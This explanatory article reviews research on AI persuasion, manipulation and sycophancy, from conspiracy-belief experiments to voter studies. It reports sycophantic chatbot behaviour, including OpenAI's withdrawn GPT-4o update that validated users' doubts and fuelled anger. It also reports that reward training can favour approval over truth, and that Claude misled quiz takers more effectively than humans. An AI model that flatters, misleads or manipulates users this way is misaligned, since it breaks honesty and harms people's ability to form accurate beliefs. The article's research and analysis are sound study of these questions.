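# AI persuasion and manipulation: does it depend on the system's superiority or on people's search for confirmation?

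## What do persuasion, manipulation and sycophancy mean, and what are the two explanations of AI influence?

AI persuasion is the influence that conversational AI systems have on what people believe, feel and do. Most of these systems are chatbots that run on large language models, which are programs trained on huge collections of writing to predict text and can hold a conversation on almost any subject. Researchers run experiments on this influence, and philosophers argue over which forms of it are acceptable. They disagree about whether it arises because the system argues better than people do or because users come looking for agreement and find it.

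There are good examples of both. In an experiment by Costello and colleagues, conversations with the model GPT-4 Turbo weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, and the change lasted. In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it had made the model "noticeably more sycophantic". The updated model tended to validate users' doubts and fuel their anger. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) cite both cases in *The AI's Poker Face*, an experiment on spoken conversations with a chatbot.

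### The vocabulary

In the broad sense used in experiments, persuasion means changing a person's belief, attitude or action through communication, by fair or unfair means. Philosophers often prefer a narrower definition. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) counts influence as persuasion when the person knows about it and meaningfully assents to it. It classes influence that the person knows about but does not assent to as coercion, and suggests that manipulation probably requires some concealment. The narrow sense is hard to apply in experiments because a shift on an opinion scale looks the same whether a sound argument or a trick produced it.

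Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user beyond what the facts warrant. Researchers define the term in different ways. According to *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), Perez and colleagues noticed in 2022 that language models repeat back a user's preferred answers, and Sharma and colleagues supplied what became a popular definition, the tendency to match the user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. Later writers drop the requirement that the answer be false. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) reserves the label for affirmation that takes the place of independent judgment or a needed correction, and excludes warmth, politeness and genuine agreement. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) similarly distinguishes sycophancy from hallucination, in which a model makes claims that have no basis in the data. A sycophantic answer may be accurate,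 but it is shaped to please the user.

Because the term is used so loosely, a result about one kind of sycophancy may not apply to others. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) notes that some studies count a chatbot as sycophantic when it accepts a factual error, others when it takes the user's side in a quarrel, backs the user's politics or fails to question how the user has framed a problem. There is also an argument for using the word sparingly. Caulfield observes in *"AI sycophancy" is not always harmful* that information technology must often take people at their word to work at all. Someone who asks for a cake recipe without nuts, for example, does not want to be questioned about the allergy.

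On the user's side, confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret and remember evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Selective exposure is the narrower tendency to choose sources or information that match one's existing views. A man who buys only newspapers he agrees with is practising selective exposure. If he buys one he disagrees with and remembers only its mistakes, he is showing confirmation bias without selective exposure.

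Post-training comes after a language model has learned to predict text, and it shapes how the model answers. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge sample answers, developers build a scoring system from those judgments, and further training pushes the model towards answers that score well. Carroll and colleagues consider it an obvious hazard that, without other constraints, this training rewards answers that win the raters' approval even when they are false.

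### When does influence become manipulation?

Philosophers usually place manipulation somewhere between rational persuasion and coercion, but agree on little else about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised March 2026) uses the example of a man, Irving, who wants a woman, Tonya, to change her plans. He can charm her, exaggerate, nag, make her feel guilty, or make her doubt her own judgment until she relies on his. These tactics all sound like manipulation, but it is harder to say what they have in common.

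One answer is that manipulation bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be a clear example if it worked the way people imagine, changing what you buy without your deliberating. Almost nothing Irving does meets that standard, so some philosophers have proposed a weaker one, on which manipulation is hidden influence. But plenty of manipulation is open, such as a guilt trip whose purpose everybody involved knows. Klenk (2022), in *(Online) Manipulation*, adds the case of Marianne, a moderate Republican who knows that the radicals she follows on Twitter want to provoke her emotionally, but still comes away resentful. An even looser definition, covering any influence that is not strictly rational, is too broad because it would include graphic pictures of smokers' lungs and wearing a suit to an interview.

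The hidden-influence version does not strictly require intent, since an influence can escape notice without anyone meaning it to, though some of its defenders write intent into the definition. It does not require superior ability either, only a target who cannot see how the influence works. Little is hidden from a user who types "tell me I'm right" and gets agreement, but one who asks "am I right?" without knowing that raters' approval shaped the answer may take a yes for an independent verdict. Carroll and colleagues concede that they cannot say in general whether the ignorance that matters is of how the system decides, how developers trained it, or that it is there at all.

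A different account holds that manipulation exploits a weakness. The philosopher Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978 that a manipulator either deceives the target or plays on some supposed weakness. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, combine this with concealment. They describe online manipulation as covert influence that works "by targeting and exploiting" people's "decision-making vulnerabilities". "Targeting" suggests an aim, but the only ability it requires is finding and using the weakness, so a flatterer can be less intelligent than the person he flatters. Confirmation bias is an obvious candidate for such a weakness. On this account, asking for agreement does not protect the user and may even be the weakness in question.

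*Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) describes manipulation as getting a person to do something that the person "was not initially inclined to do". One could therefore object that a chatbot does not manipulate someone who already leans towards quitting her job and asks it to approve, since she had the inclination before the conversation began. The objection has some force if the chatbot merely echoes her, but less if she only wanted to complain about her job at first and decided to resign during the conversation.

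Klenk's own proposal focuses on the influencer rather than the target. Roughly, someone acts manipulatively when he tries to get another person to do, think or feel something without caring whether his method shows that person any reasons there may be for it. He need not hide anything or use bad arguments. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, borrows Moti Gorin's example of a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because she expects such arguments to win the election, and who would use slogans if they polled better. Klenk now calls this the indifference view, and he has replaced the influencer's intention with a function so that the view can cover software. For example, a video site's recommender system has the function of keeping people watching. Whether the next video gives them a reason to watch it does not affect the selection.

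The indifference view can be tested by asking whether the same influence would have occurred if it had revealed no reasons. For a sycophantic chatbot, the test is whether it would still have said "yes" if the facts had been different, or would have said "no" if the user had believed the opposite. The user's request does not settle the matter, because Klenk makes manipulative action depend on the influencer and not on how the target responds. The case is harder to judge when a user asks for the best argument for her own view and gets real reasons. A chatbot rewarded in training only for shifting opinions fails the same test, even if every claim it makes is true. An obvious objection is that the view is too broad, since it would count a great deal of ordinary selling as manipulation. Klenk accepts that it would, but adds that manipulation in his sense is not always wrong. He also admits that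 the view still has to avoid classifying all generative AI as manipulative.

Carroll and colleagues analyse manipulation by AI systems along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward during training. It has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. This definition is deliberately thin, and they make no claim about consciousness. A system can have an incentive without intent, since training may never lead it to exploit the opportunity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists options for anyone who thinks that machines lack intent: they can drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, deny that machines manipulate, say that machines do so only in a looser sense, or blame designers who took too little care.

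The accounts differ on intent, but none requires the manipulator to be cleverer than the target. Calling a chatbot manipulative therefore does not establish whether its influence came from its own abilities or from the user's wish to be right.

### The two explanations

The case for the system's superiority assumes that people change their minds when they meet good reasons. A chatbot can produce reasons on any topic, fit them to the doubt a person has just voiced, and keep doing so without tiring or losing its temper. Few human opponents can do all of this, and Frantzi and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models rivalled or exceeded human persuaders. But "superiority" covers several advantages that an experimenter can test separately. One is better reasoning, which makes each argument stronger. Another is the greater knowledge and fluency that a larger model may have whether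 or not its logic is better, which one could check by giving models of different sizes the same post-training. A third, cruder advantage is greater speed and volume. This can be measured by claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation, which could be higher for a chatbot even if its arguments were no better than anyone else's.

The rival explanation starts with people's decisions about whether to consult a chatbot, which one to use, and what to type. Du (2025), in *Confirmation Bias in Generative AI Chatbots*, gives the example of a user who asks how a hidden organisation "secretly" arranged some event. The question presupposes the plot, and a program that continues text plausibly is apt to supply the details. Each answer builds on the earlier ones, which reinforces the premise. Post-training that favours satisfied users also makes agreement with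 the premise more likely. The user may end up treating the answers as independent confirmation of a story that came mostly from the question. Du's article is a perspective piece with no new data, so these mechanisms are hypotheses. They require only that people, however intelligent, ask questions in the terms in which they already think.

The user's part can also be divided into choice of source, wording of questions and trust in agreeable answers. Choice of source can matter before the conversation begins, and researchers can test for it by letting some people pick their chatbot and assigning one to others. Wording matters if a slanted question and a neutral one draw different answers from the same model. Dana Calacci of Pennsylvania State University told Scientific American, in *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, that language models are very sensitive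 to such surface changes. The article mentions a study, not yet peer-reviewed, in which changing pronouns or tone could flip a model's moral advice. Trust in agreeable answers comes from the reader, and isolating it would require keeping the quality of an answer fixed while varying only whether it agrees with the person reading it.

There is a third possible source of influence, which belongs to neither story. A model may have a default slant, a position it leans towards on an issue when nobody has told it to take one. The slant can come from the text it learned from or from post-training, and it needs neither unusual skill nor a user in search of comfort. The three sources lead one to expect different things:

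| | System's superiority | User's search for confirmation | Default slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of change | Away from the initial view, towards what the system argues for | Further along the initial view | Towards one position, whatever the user believed |
| A more capable model | Larger effects | Little difference, unless the model also agrees more readily | No particular difference, unless the slant changes |
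| The user states the opposite opinion | The system's case stays put | The answer flips with the opinion | The lean stays put |

None of these tests can separate the two explanations on its own. A more capable model might also be better at finding respectable reasons for what the user already thinks, so effects could grow with capability even if the confirmation explanation is right. Movement away from an initial view doesn't prove that the model argued better, since some people start the conversation because they have begun to doubt that view. A model's default slant can look like evidence for both explanations. If the model leans towards one side of an issue, people who oppose that side move away from their initial view, which looks like superior persuasion, while people who support it move further in the direction they already favoured, which looks like confirmation.

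The two main explanations can also both hold, for different people or within one conversation, since a chatbot can push a view while flattering the user. Frantzi and colleagues told some of their chatbots to maintain a stance on feminism, but still coded about 87 per cent of those conversations as sycophantic. They counted disagreement as sycophantic if it was so soft that it left the user's position effectively uncontested.

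### How researchers measure an effect

Suppose, to take an invented example, that researchers ask people how far they agree with some statement on a scale from 0 to 100. They assign half of them at random to talk with a chatbot that argues for the statement, and then they ask everyone again. The treated group goes from an average of 60 to 74. The control group, which had no such conversation, goes from 60 to 61. The effect is the difference between the two changes:

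(74 − 60) − (61 − 60) = 13 percentage points.

The control group shows how much people's answers would have changed anyway. People reconsider a question after answering it once, or pick a slightly different number the second time for no reason. Without the control group, the researchers would have attributed a 14-point change to the chatbot.

An effect of 13 points does not by itself favour either explanation. Everyone in the treated group might have started at 60, already leaning towards agreement, and moved to 74. Or half might have started at 30 and half at 90, with the doubters rising to 58 and the believers staying at 90. The averages are again 60 and 74, but now the whole change comes from people moving away from their initial view. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to measure the effect separately for people with different initial views.

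An experiment that reports only the average shift towards an assigned side is well suited to detecting persuasion by argument, but it can miss the effect of confirmation almost entirely. Suppose a chatbot agrees with everybody in a group where half the people start at 30 and half at 90. If the first half drop to 20 and the second half rise to 100, everyone has become more extreme, but the average is still 60.

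The feminism experiment's fuller design detected influence even from a chatbot with no assigned stance. Frantzi and colleagues asked 616 people in Britain to rate feminism from 0 ("not gone far enough") to 10 ("gone too far"), before and after a spoken conversation of up to twelve minutes with GPT-4o. The control group instead recorded a short statement of their own views, to separate the chatbot's effect from that of thinking aloud about feminism. Relative to that group, a chatbot instructed to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough moved answers 0.96 points in its direction, and one with the opposite instructions moved them 0.38 points the other way. The chatbot with no assigned stance moved answers 0.37 points towards "not far enough", equivalent to nearly 4 points on a 0–100 scale.

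That last figure is what we would expect if the model had a default slant. The people who began on the other side moved more, though they also had more room to move. The result comes from one model, now retired, and one topic. Frantzi and colleagues also acknowledge that persuasive arguments for "too far" may be scarcer, whatever the model's leanings.

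## Do people use search engines and chatbots to confirm what they already believe?

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told volunteers that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule. They had to work out the rule by proposing other sets of three numbers, and after each one he told them whether it fitted. A typical volunteer guessed "numbers going up by two", tried 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, was told that both fitted, and announced the guess as the answer. But Wason's rule was any three numbers in increasing order. The volunteer could have discovered the mistake by trying a set they expected to fail, such as 1, 2, 7.

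The volunteers were unlikely to have strong feelings about a rule for number triples, but they still tested their guesses by looking for examples that fit. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that this is often a sensible way to test an idea, and that it fails in Wason's task because the true rule is much broader than people's first guess. Raymond Nickerson's 1998 review of confirmation bias uses the term mainly for selectivity that people don't notice in themselves, as opposed to the deliberate case-building of a lawyer.

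People can end up with one-sided evidence because they want reassurance, or because they happened to ask a question whose likely answer was yes. The difference matters for chatbots because people who want reassurance tend to avoid or dismiss a contrary answer, while those who only asked a lopsided question may readily accept one.

Research on selective exposure mostly concerns the wish for reassurance. In the usual experiment, people state a view and then choose what to read from a list of titles, half supporting that view and half opposing it. Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009), in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, pooled these studies and found a moderate preference for the supporting titles, with d = 0.36. (Cohen's d measures a difference in standard deviations, the typical spread of scores.) *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* translates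 this into 1.92 supporting items for every opposing one, across 91 studies, which means people chose the opposing side about a third of the time.

The preference for agreeing material was weaker when people weren't very committed to their view, when it had little to do with their values, or when they were confident it was right. It was also weaker among open-minded people, when the available material looked poor, and when people had just seen support for their view. It reversed when opposing material helped people do what they were trying to do. For instance, people who expect to take part in a debate choose more of the other side's arguments because they will have to answer them.

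### What people type

People's search terms can lean toward one answer before they see any results. Between the 2020 US election and the inauguration, people in states with a higher Republican vote share were more likely to search for "Trump won" than "Biden won". *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) opens with this pattern and then reports 21 studies of nearly 10,000 people.

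They first asked 768 people for their beliefs on six topics, such as the health effects of caffeine and the future of petrol prices, and then for the search term they would use to learn more. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis rated which way each term leaned. Depending on the topic, between 9 and 34 per cent of the terms leaned one way or the other, and those terms tended to match what the person already believed. The correlations between beliefs and search terms ran from 0.13 to 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.34 among 713 other people, who each chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about.

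These correlations are reliable but small. Squaring them shows that initial views explain roughly 2 to 12 per cent of the variation in how search terms leaned. In the food and drink study, only 8 per cent of people said they had chosen their term to confirm what they believed, and excluding them barely changed the result. People may not know or admit their motives, but the pattern looks more like that of Wason's volunteers than that of people avoiding bad news.

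To test how slanted search terms affect beliefs, Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people to search Google for one of two opposite phrases, such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad", and then asked for their beliefs. On all six topics, beliefs differed in the direction of the assigned phrase, most for nuclear energy (d = 1.39) and least for crime rates (d = 0.29). In a check on the caffeine study, another group saw identical results under different supposed search terms, and their beliefs did not differ. The effect therefore came from the search results, not from reading a suggestive phrase.

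ChatGPT produced much the same pattern. Leung and Urminsky showed 774 people answers that the GPT-3.5 version had given to the opposite phrases. Participants' beliefs again leaned towards the phrase behind the answer they read, with gaps of about half a standard deviation for petrol prices, crime and nuclear energy. This happened even though the answers acknowledged the opposing viewpoint. The gap was much smaller than with Google for nuclear energy but larger for crime, so the experiment gives no general reason to think that a chatbot's answer is worse than a page of links. Participants also couldn't ask follow-up questions, and the model is several generations old.

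Another experiment gives a better idea of how much people's own wording keeps their beliefs in place. Of 751 people, some searched Google for caffeine's health effects in their own words, and the rest used the broad phrase "caffeine health benefits and risks". Each extra point of initial belief was associated with 0.64 extra points of belief afterwards among people who used their own words, and 0.55 among the rest. That difference is real but modest. The slant of people's wording accounted for only 0.045 of the 0.64, or about 7 per cent. Beliefs mostly carried over for other reasons, presumably including that one search doesn't provide much evidence.

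Changing the results helped. A second search made no improvement, and asking people beforehand to imagine the opposite search roughly halved the gap between those who looked up caffeine's benefits and those who looked up its risks. When 793 people asked a chatbot about age and mental ability, one version gave the most relevant answer and the other covered several perspectives at the same length. People who got the broader answer ended up with a more favourable view of ageing minds, averaging 3.98 against 3.40, and rated the answer just as useful. *Your search engine queries also maintain your online echo chamber* (Young, 2025) reports that 84 per cent of people in a small survey of 101 said they would like a "Search Broadly" button on Google.

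People took in the broader answers easily, which suggests that many of them had not been avoiding the other side. But few people see their views on caffeine as a big part of their identity, and Leung and Urminsky expect more resistance on topics where people are motivated to keep their beliefs. A shift in average beliefs also doesn't show that anyone's beliefs became more accurate. Where one side of a question is wrong, a balanced answer could make people's beliefs less accurate, and Leung told Biz New Orleans that the team still has to work out when broader results would expose people to more inaccurate content.

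Evidence from politics and science is mixed. Silston et al. (2023) built a search engine for information about genetically modified foods and found that people's searches often reflected their prior beliefs and the mood of the media coverage. Conference notes at snurb.info describe a study of searches about a referendum that found no selective exposure in people's queries. Instead, people worded their queries according to the result they expected. The two findings may be compatible, since a query that reflects a belief, such as "Trump won", can also reflect what the person expects to be true.

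### Separating the user's choice from the algorithm

People may read one-sided news because they chose it or because the platform put it in front of them. Slechten, Courtois and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting the Selective Exposure Perspective to Algorithmically Governed Platforms*, tested this by changing the order of results in a tracked version of Google Search while people looked for social and political information. The ranking made a difference, but people still steered towards material that fitted their prior beliefs.

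Outside the laboratory, researchers need a record of both what people saw and what they opened. For *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022; revised version in *Nature*, 2023), Robertson, Green and colleagues recruited Americans around the 2018 and 2020 elections to install a browser extension that saved the Google results on their screens. The team combined these results with records of the links participants followed and the sites they visited. Each news site got a score from −1, if only Democrats shared it on Twitter, to 1, if only Republicans did. The figures below are the differences in average score between strong Republicans and strong Democrats.

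| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News in the Google results they saw | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Results they followed | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All the news they visited online | 0.206 | 0.134 |

The gap between the two sides grows as people have more choice over what they see. If Google had been giving each side its own news, the gap in the top row would already be large. Even the largest figures are small on a two-point scale, and the last one is about the distance between Fox News and the further-right site Breitbart. People's search terms also partly explained the small differences in what Google showed them. So slanted wording probably does affect the results of ordinary searches, but much less than an experiment that makes people type opposite slogans would suggest.

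YouTube's recommender has more chances to influence what people watch because it always suggests another video. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) had four automated accounts watch the same 60 videos from a real person's viewing history. One account then watched the next 60 videos in that history, while the other three each followed a fixed rule, such as always taking the top recommendation. The difference between the first account's viewing and that of the other three estimates what the person's own choices added beyond the recommendations.

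The team did this for 125 viewers, most of whom watched far-right channels. The accounts that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan viewing than the real people did, and the difference was largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate news, and far-right videos essentially disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos. One could object that the real viewing histories already included clicks on recommendations, so the method can't show how people first acquired their tastes. But the results do count against the idea that YouTube, after its 2019 changes, was pushing people toward more extreme videos than they wanted to watch.

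### From the search box to the chatbot

These studies can separate what people choose from what they are offered because search engines and video sites show several options. A chatbot usually gives one answer, so users have to choose earlier, when they word the question or decide which chatbot to ask.

In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, an early study of chatbot search, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) asked 115 Americans to research a controversial policy and write a short essay about it. The policy was universal health care, student debt relief or federal money for sanctuary cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. Some people used an ordinary search engine, some a chatbot built on GPT-4, and some the same chatbot with links to its sources. All three systems drew on the same balanced collection of 47 documents for each topic, and everyone had to make at least three queries.

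The main measure was the percentage of a person's queries that fitted their initial view minus the percentage that went against it. It averaged 1.5 percentage points with the search engine, 15 with the chatbot, and 16 with the chatbot that gave sources. People using the chatbots made about three and a half queries each, so the extra slant towards their initial view comes to roughly half a query per person.

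Opinions did not measurably shift in any group, and the essays were equally one-sided in all three. Afterwards, people read two new articles, one on each side. On a five-point scale, chatbot users agreed with the article that matched their views 1.8 or 1.9 points more than with the other, compared with 0.8 points for people who had used the search engine. The gap in trust between the two articles was also larger for chatbot users, but only the chatbot version with sources differed reliably from the search engine.

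Comparing the queries alone can miss selectivity among search engine users, who can type a neutral phrase and then choose links that match their views. On average, they opened 4.5 articles on their own side and 3.3 on the other. The chatbot offered no list of links, so some of the slant in its users' questions may reflect the same selectivity. The difference in reactions to the articles is harder to explain this way, but it comes from groups of about 40 people.

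In the second experiment, the chatbot was instructed to support some participants' views and oppose others', and it drew on documents that matched those instructions. The paper's introduction gives 213 participants, but the group sizes add up to 223. That total includes 75 people who had used the neutral chatbots in the first experiment and served again as the comparison group.

| | Agreeing chatbot | Neutral chatbot | Opposing chatbot |
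|---|---|---|---|
| Slant of queries towards initial view | 42.9% | 15.6% | 12.3% |
| Change of opinion towards initial view (6-point scale) | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Slant of essay towards initial view | 51.7% | 34.8% | 15.6% |
| Extra agreement with the congenial article | 2.44 | 1.84 | 1.51 |

The agreeing chatbot nearly tripled the slant in people's questions. When Sharma and colleagues compared it with the neutral chatbot, its effect on opinions was small and fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The opposing chatbot changed people's essays but had little effect on their opinions or questions. The neutral group came from the earlier experiment, so the safest comparison is between the agreeing and opposing chatbots, which shows clear differences in questions, essays and agreement.

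The chatbot's agreement led people to ask for more agreement, which is odd. In the older research that Hart and colleagues pooled, people whose view had just received support became less interested in material that agreed with them, as one would expect if they had wanted reassurance and now had it. People in this experiment may have been going along with the conversation. One participant wrote "Tell me about the arguments in favor of sanctuary cities" after saying yes to more information. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people may adapt to the way their partner talks, and express opinions more freely to a partner who shares them. If so, the chatbot caused some of the one-sided searching that a reader of the logs would attribute to the user.

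Nobody appears to have published a direct repeat of these experiments on political topics with current models. The closest recent work, *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), compared a chat interface with ordinary search over a catalogue of live events. It found that people using chat explored less of the catalogue and more often asked for things it didn't contain. They could only ask for what they believed was there, and the results reflected those beliefs, which can happen without a political motive.

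Since 2024, chatbots have also increasingly searched the web themselves. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found this in conversations donated by users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The chatbots often send several queries for one request, and rewrite them using both the search results and what the user said earlier. A user's slant could therefore affect the queries even if his latest question was neutral, or the extra queries could dilute it.

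### Do people choose a chatbot that shares their politics?

Many people choose a chatbot that shares their political outlook when the choice is made obvious. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models*, built two fact-checking chatbots on GPT-5.1. One searched only left-leaning American news sites and the other only right-leaning ones, and each was instructed to reflect that outlook. In an experiment with 293 adults who could pick either, 88.8 per cent of liberals chose the left-leaning chatbot and 64.2 per cent of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. The experiment offered no neutral chatbot, so it did not measure how many people would have preferred one.

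People also sort themselves by politics when they have a reason to be accurate. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) draws on an experiment in which 1,884 Americans saw answers from four AI systems and then chose one to use, with money as a reward for accuracy. Democrats and Republicans chose differently, even though the systems probably differed only modestly in substance, and 71 per cent of choices repeated the previous one. Given the reward, at least some participants presumably thought the system they found congenial was better. The repeated choices could also reflect habit.

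Preliminary work cited by He and colleagues suggests that on the social network X, where users can ask a chatbot to check a post, Republicans tend to choose Grok over the more neutral Perplexity. They may be seeking confirmation, but they may also be reacting to the other chatbots available. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), a study of 7,434 people, found that liberals approved more than conservatives did of the default answers from every model except Grok. A conservative who thinks most chatbots lean left might choose Grok to correct for it, and a liberal might do the same if most seemed to lean right.

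People don't always avoid the other side, either. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), partisans chose between talking with an opponent and the unpleasant task of reflecting on their own death. They were more willing to talk when the opponent was a chatbot speaking for the other party than when it was a person. Some of people's apparent preference for agreement may therefore come from a dislike of arguing with other people.

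### Does appetite limit how far false content spreads?

*Misinformation Reloaded?*, a 2023 article by Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, argues that generative AI might not matter much for the spread of false content, because demand limits how much of it people consume. They point out that false stories were already plentiful and easy to produce, yet most people saw few of them. The heavy consumers were a small group who went looking for such material and already had more than they could read.

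In *The Marketplace of Rationalizations*, the philosopher Dan Williams argues that people often want to believe something but need a justification they can defend to themselves and others. Pundits and media outlets compete to provide these justifications in return for money, attention and status. They can do so without lying, by selecting which truths to present, and their customers may be very intelligent. A chatbot that writes justifications on request would presumably make them easier to get, even for a person with an unusual belief that no pundit has taken up. This complicates the argument that supply hardly matters.

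Robertson and colleagues provide some of the best support for the demand-side view. In 2020, unreliable sites appeared on only 0.72 per cent of the Google results pages that their average participant saw. About 12 per cent of participants accounted for 90 per cent of visits to unreliable news. The YouTube results also support this view, because the heaviest viewers of far-right videos watched more of them than they would have by following the recommendations.

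But the argument is much more about how many people will encounter false content than about how it affects those who do. In several of Leung and Urminsky's experiments, people wanted the same information on average but were randomly given different results, and their beliefs followed those results. The difference in beliefs came entirely from what they were shown. With a chatbot, what people are shown would matter most when they ask an ordinary question and aren't particularly looking for false content.

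People ask chatbots many ordinary questions and also use them to check claims. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reviews an experiment in which people using a chatbot checked claims faster than people reading Wikipedia passages, and about as accurately. In another experiment, people comparing options with ChatGPT visited fewer outside websites than people using Google, but their choices were no worse. This is convenient, but it leaves them more dependent on the one answer they get.

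Choosing a like-minded source also doesn't determine what a person concludes from it. In their other experiment, He and colleagues had 412 people rate their trust in eight political headlines and then check four with the left-leaning chatbot and four with the right-leaning one. Trust in false headlines fell and trust in true ones rose, even when the chatbot's politics were opposed to the user's. Opposing politics made a difference only for true headlines from the other side, which gained less trust when the chatbot was also from the other side. However, trust also changed when the chatbot was wrong or reached no clear verdict, so someone who consulted it without wanting a particular answer could still be misinformed.

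## Can AI change the minds of people who disagree, and does it do so better than skilled humans?

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on social media that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". He gave no evidence for this prediction. The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post, which drew 3.7 million views, and Lee (2023) covered it for Fox News in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*. Less than two years later the news site PsyPost ran Dolan's *Scientists demonstrate that "AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality"* (2025), an article about a single experiment with GPT-4.

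The term "superhuman" doesn't specify which humans an AI out-persuades or whose minds it changes. A chatbot might be more persuasive than a random person hired online but less persuasive than a good campaigner. It might also succeed mainly with people who were already half convinced. The early experiments each addressed only some of these questions.

### The first results

The 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues is good evidence that chatbots can shift the beliefs of people who disagree with them. GPT-4 argued with people against conspiracy theories they believed. According to *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, belief fell by about 21 per cent, and the change was still there ten days and two months later. For someone who began at 80 on a 0–100 scale, that would be a drop to about 63. Because the chatbot was contradicting these people, a wish for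 agreement can't explain the change.

Later work makes it less likely that the chatbots succeeded because people trusted a machine to be neutral where they would have suspected a person. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the conversations still worked when people thought the chatbot was human. A different team, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that chatbots succeed despite people seeing them as AI, not because of it. None of this shows that a well-informed human would have done worse.

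The experiment behind the PsyPost headline did include human opponents. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people hold ten-minute written debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued a randomly assigned side against either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received the person's age, gender, politics and a few other details. People rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate, and the team measured how far they moved towards their opponent's side.

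With the personal details, GPT-4 had 81 per cent higher odds than a human opponent of getting more agreement. Without them, its odds were 22 per cent higher, but the margin of error ran from 16 per cent lower to 77 per cent higher, so it may have had no advantage. The paper originally reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the details than without them, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in an *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. The personalised version's advantage over humans still stands.

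This is only modest evidence that the system is superhuman, because the human opponents were ordinary participants with no training and little reason to try hard. The team also assigned sides at random, so some people had to argue against their own opinion. When they moved towards their opponent's position, they were moving back towards what they already thought.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, addressed the problem of effort by paying for results. People earned money for correct answers on a ten-question quiz with two options per question. A persuader, either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to steer them towards an assigned answer, which was correct about half the time. Human persuaders earned money when they succeeded.

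Quiz takers chose the assigned answer 67.5 per cent of the time with Claude and 59.9 per cent with a human. They would have chosen it about 50 per cent of the time with no persuader, since the assigned answers were random, so Claude's influence was nearly twice as large as the humans'. Claude was especially good at misleading people. Quiz takers working alone got 70 per cent right, compared with 62 per cent when a human tried to mislead them and 55 per cent when Claude did.

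Claude's lead was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by roughly a point with each later question. People who stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed its suggestions 60.5 per cent of the time afterwards, down from 72.6. Human persuaders lost no influence in the same situation. A second model, DeepSeek v3, had no reliable overall lead over humans. The questions covered things like trivia and optical illusions, so few quiz takers would have had strong convictions to give up.

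*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled experiments that compared language models with human communicators. The models were more persuasive in some experiments, equally persuasive in others, and less persuasive in the rest, largely because the experiments differed in context.

### Voters before an election

People who have picked a candidate weeks before an election are harder to persuade. Before the 2024 presidential election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues asked 2,306 Americans to rate their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on a 0–100 scale (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, *Nature*, December 2025). Each person then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one of the two candidates. The chatbot knew the person's starting preference and was told to be respectful and stick to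 facts. Participants knew that it would try to persuade them, according to a press release on the study (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

In conversations about policy, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump. Czarnek gave these figures in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*, which puts the effect at roughly four times that of political advertising in 2016 and 2020. David Rand, a senior author of the study, told Scientific American that it was "not a huge effect". About a third of it remained a month later, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary that *Nature* published alongside the study.

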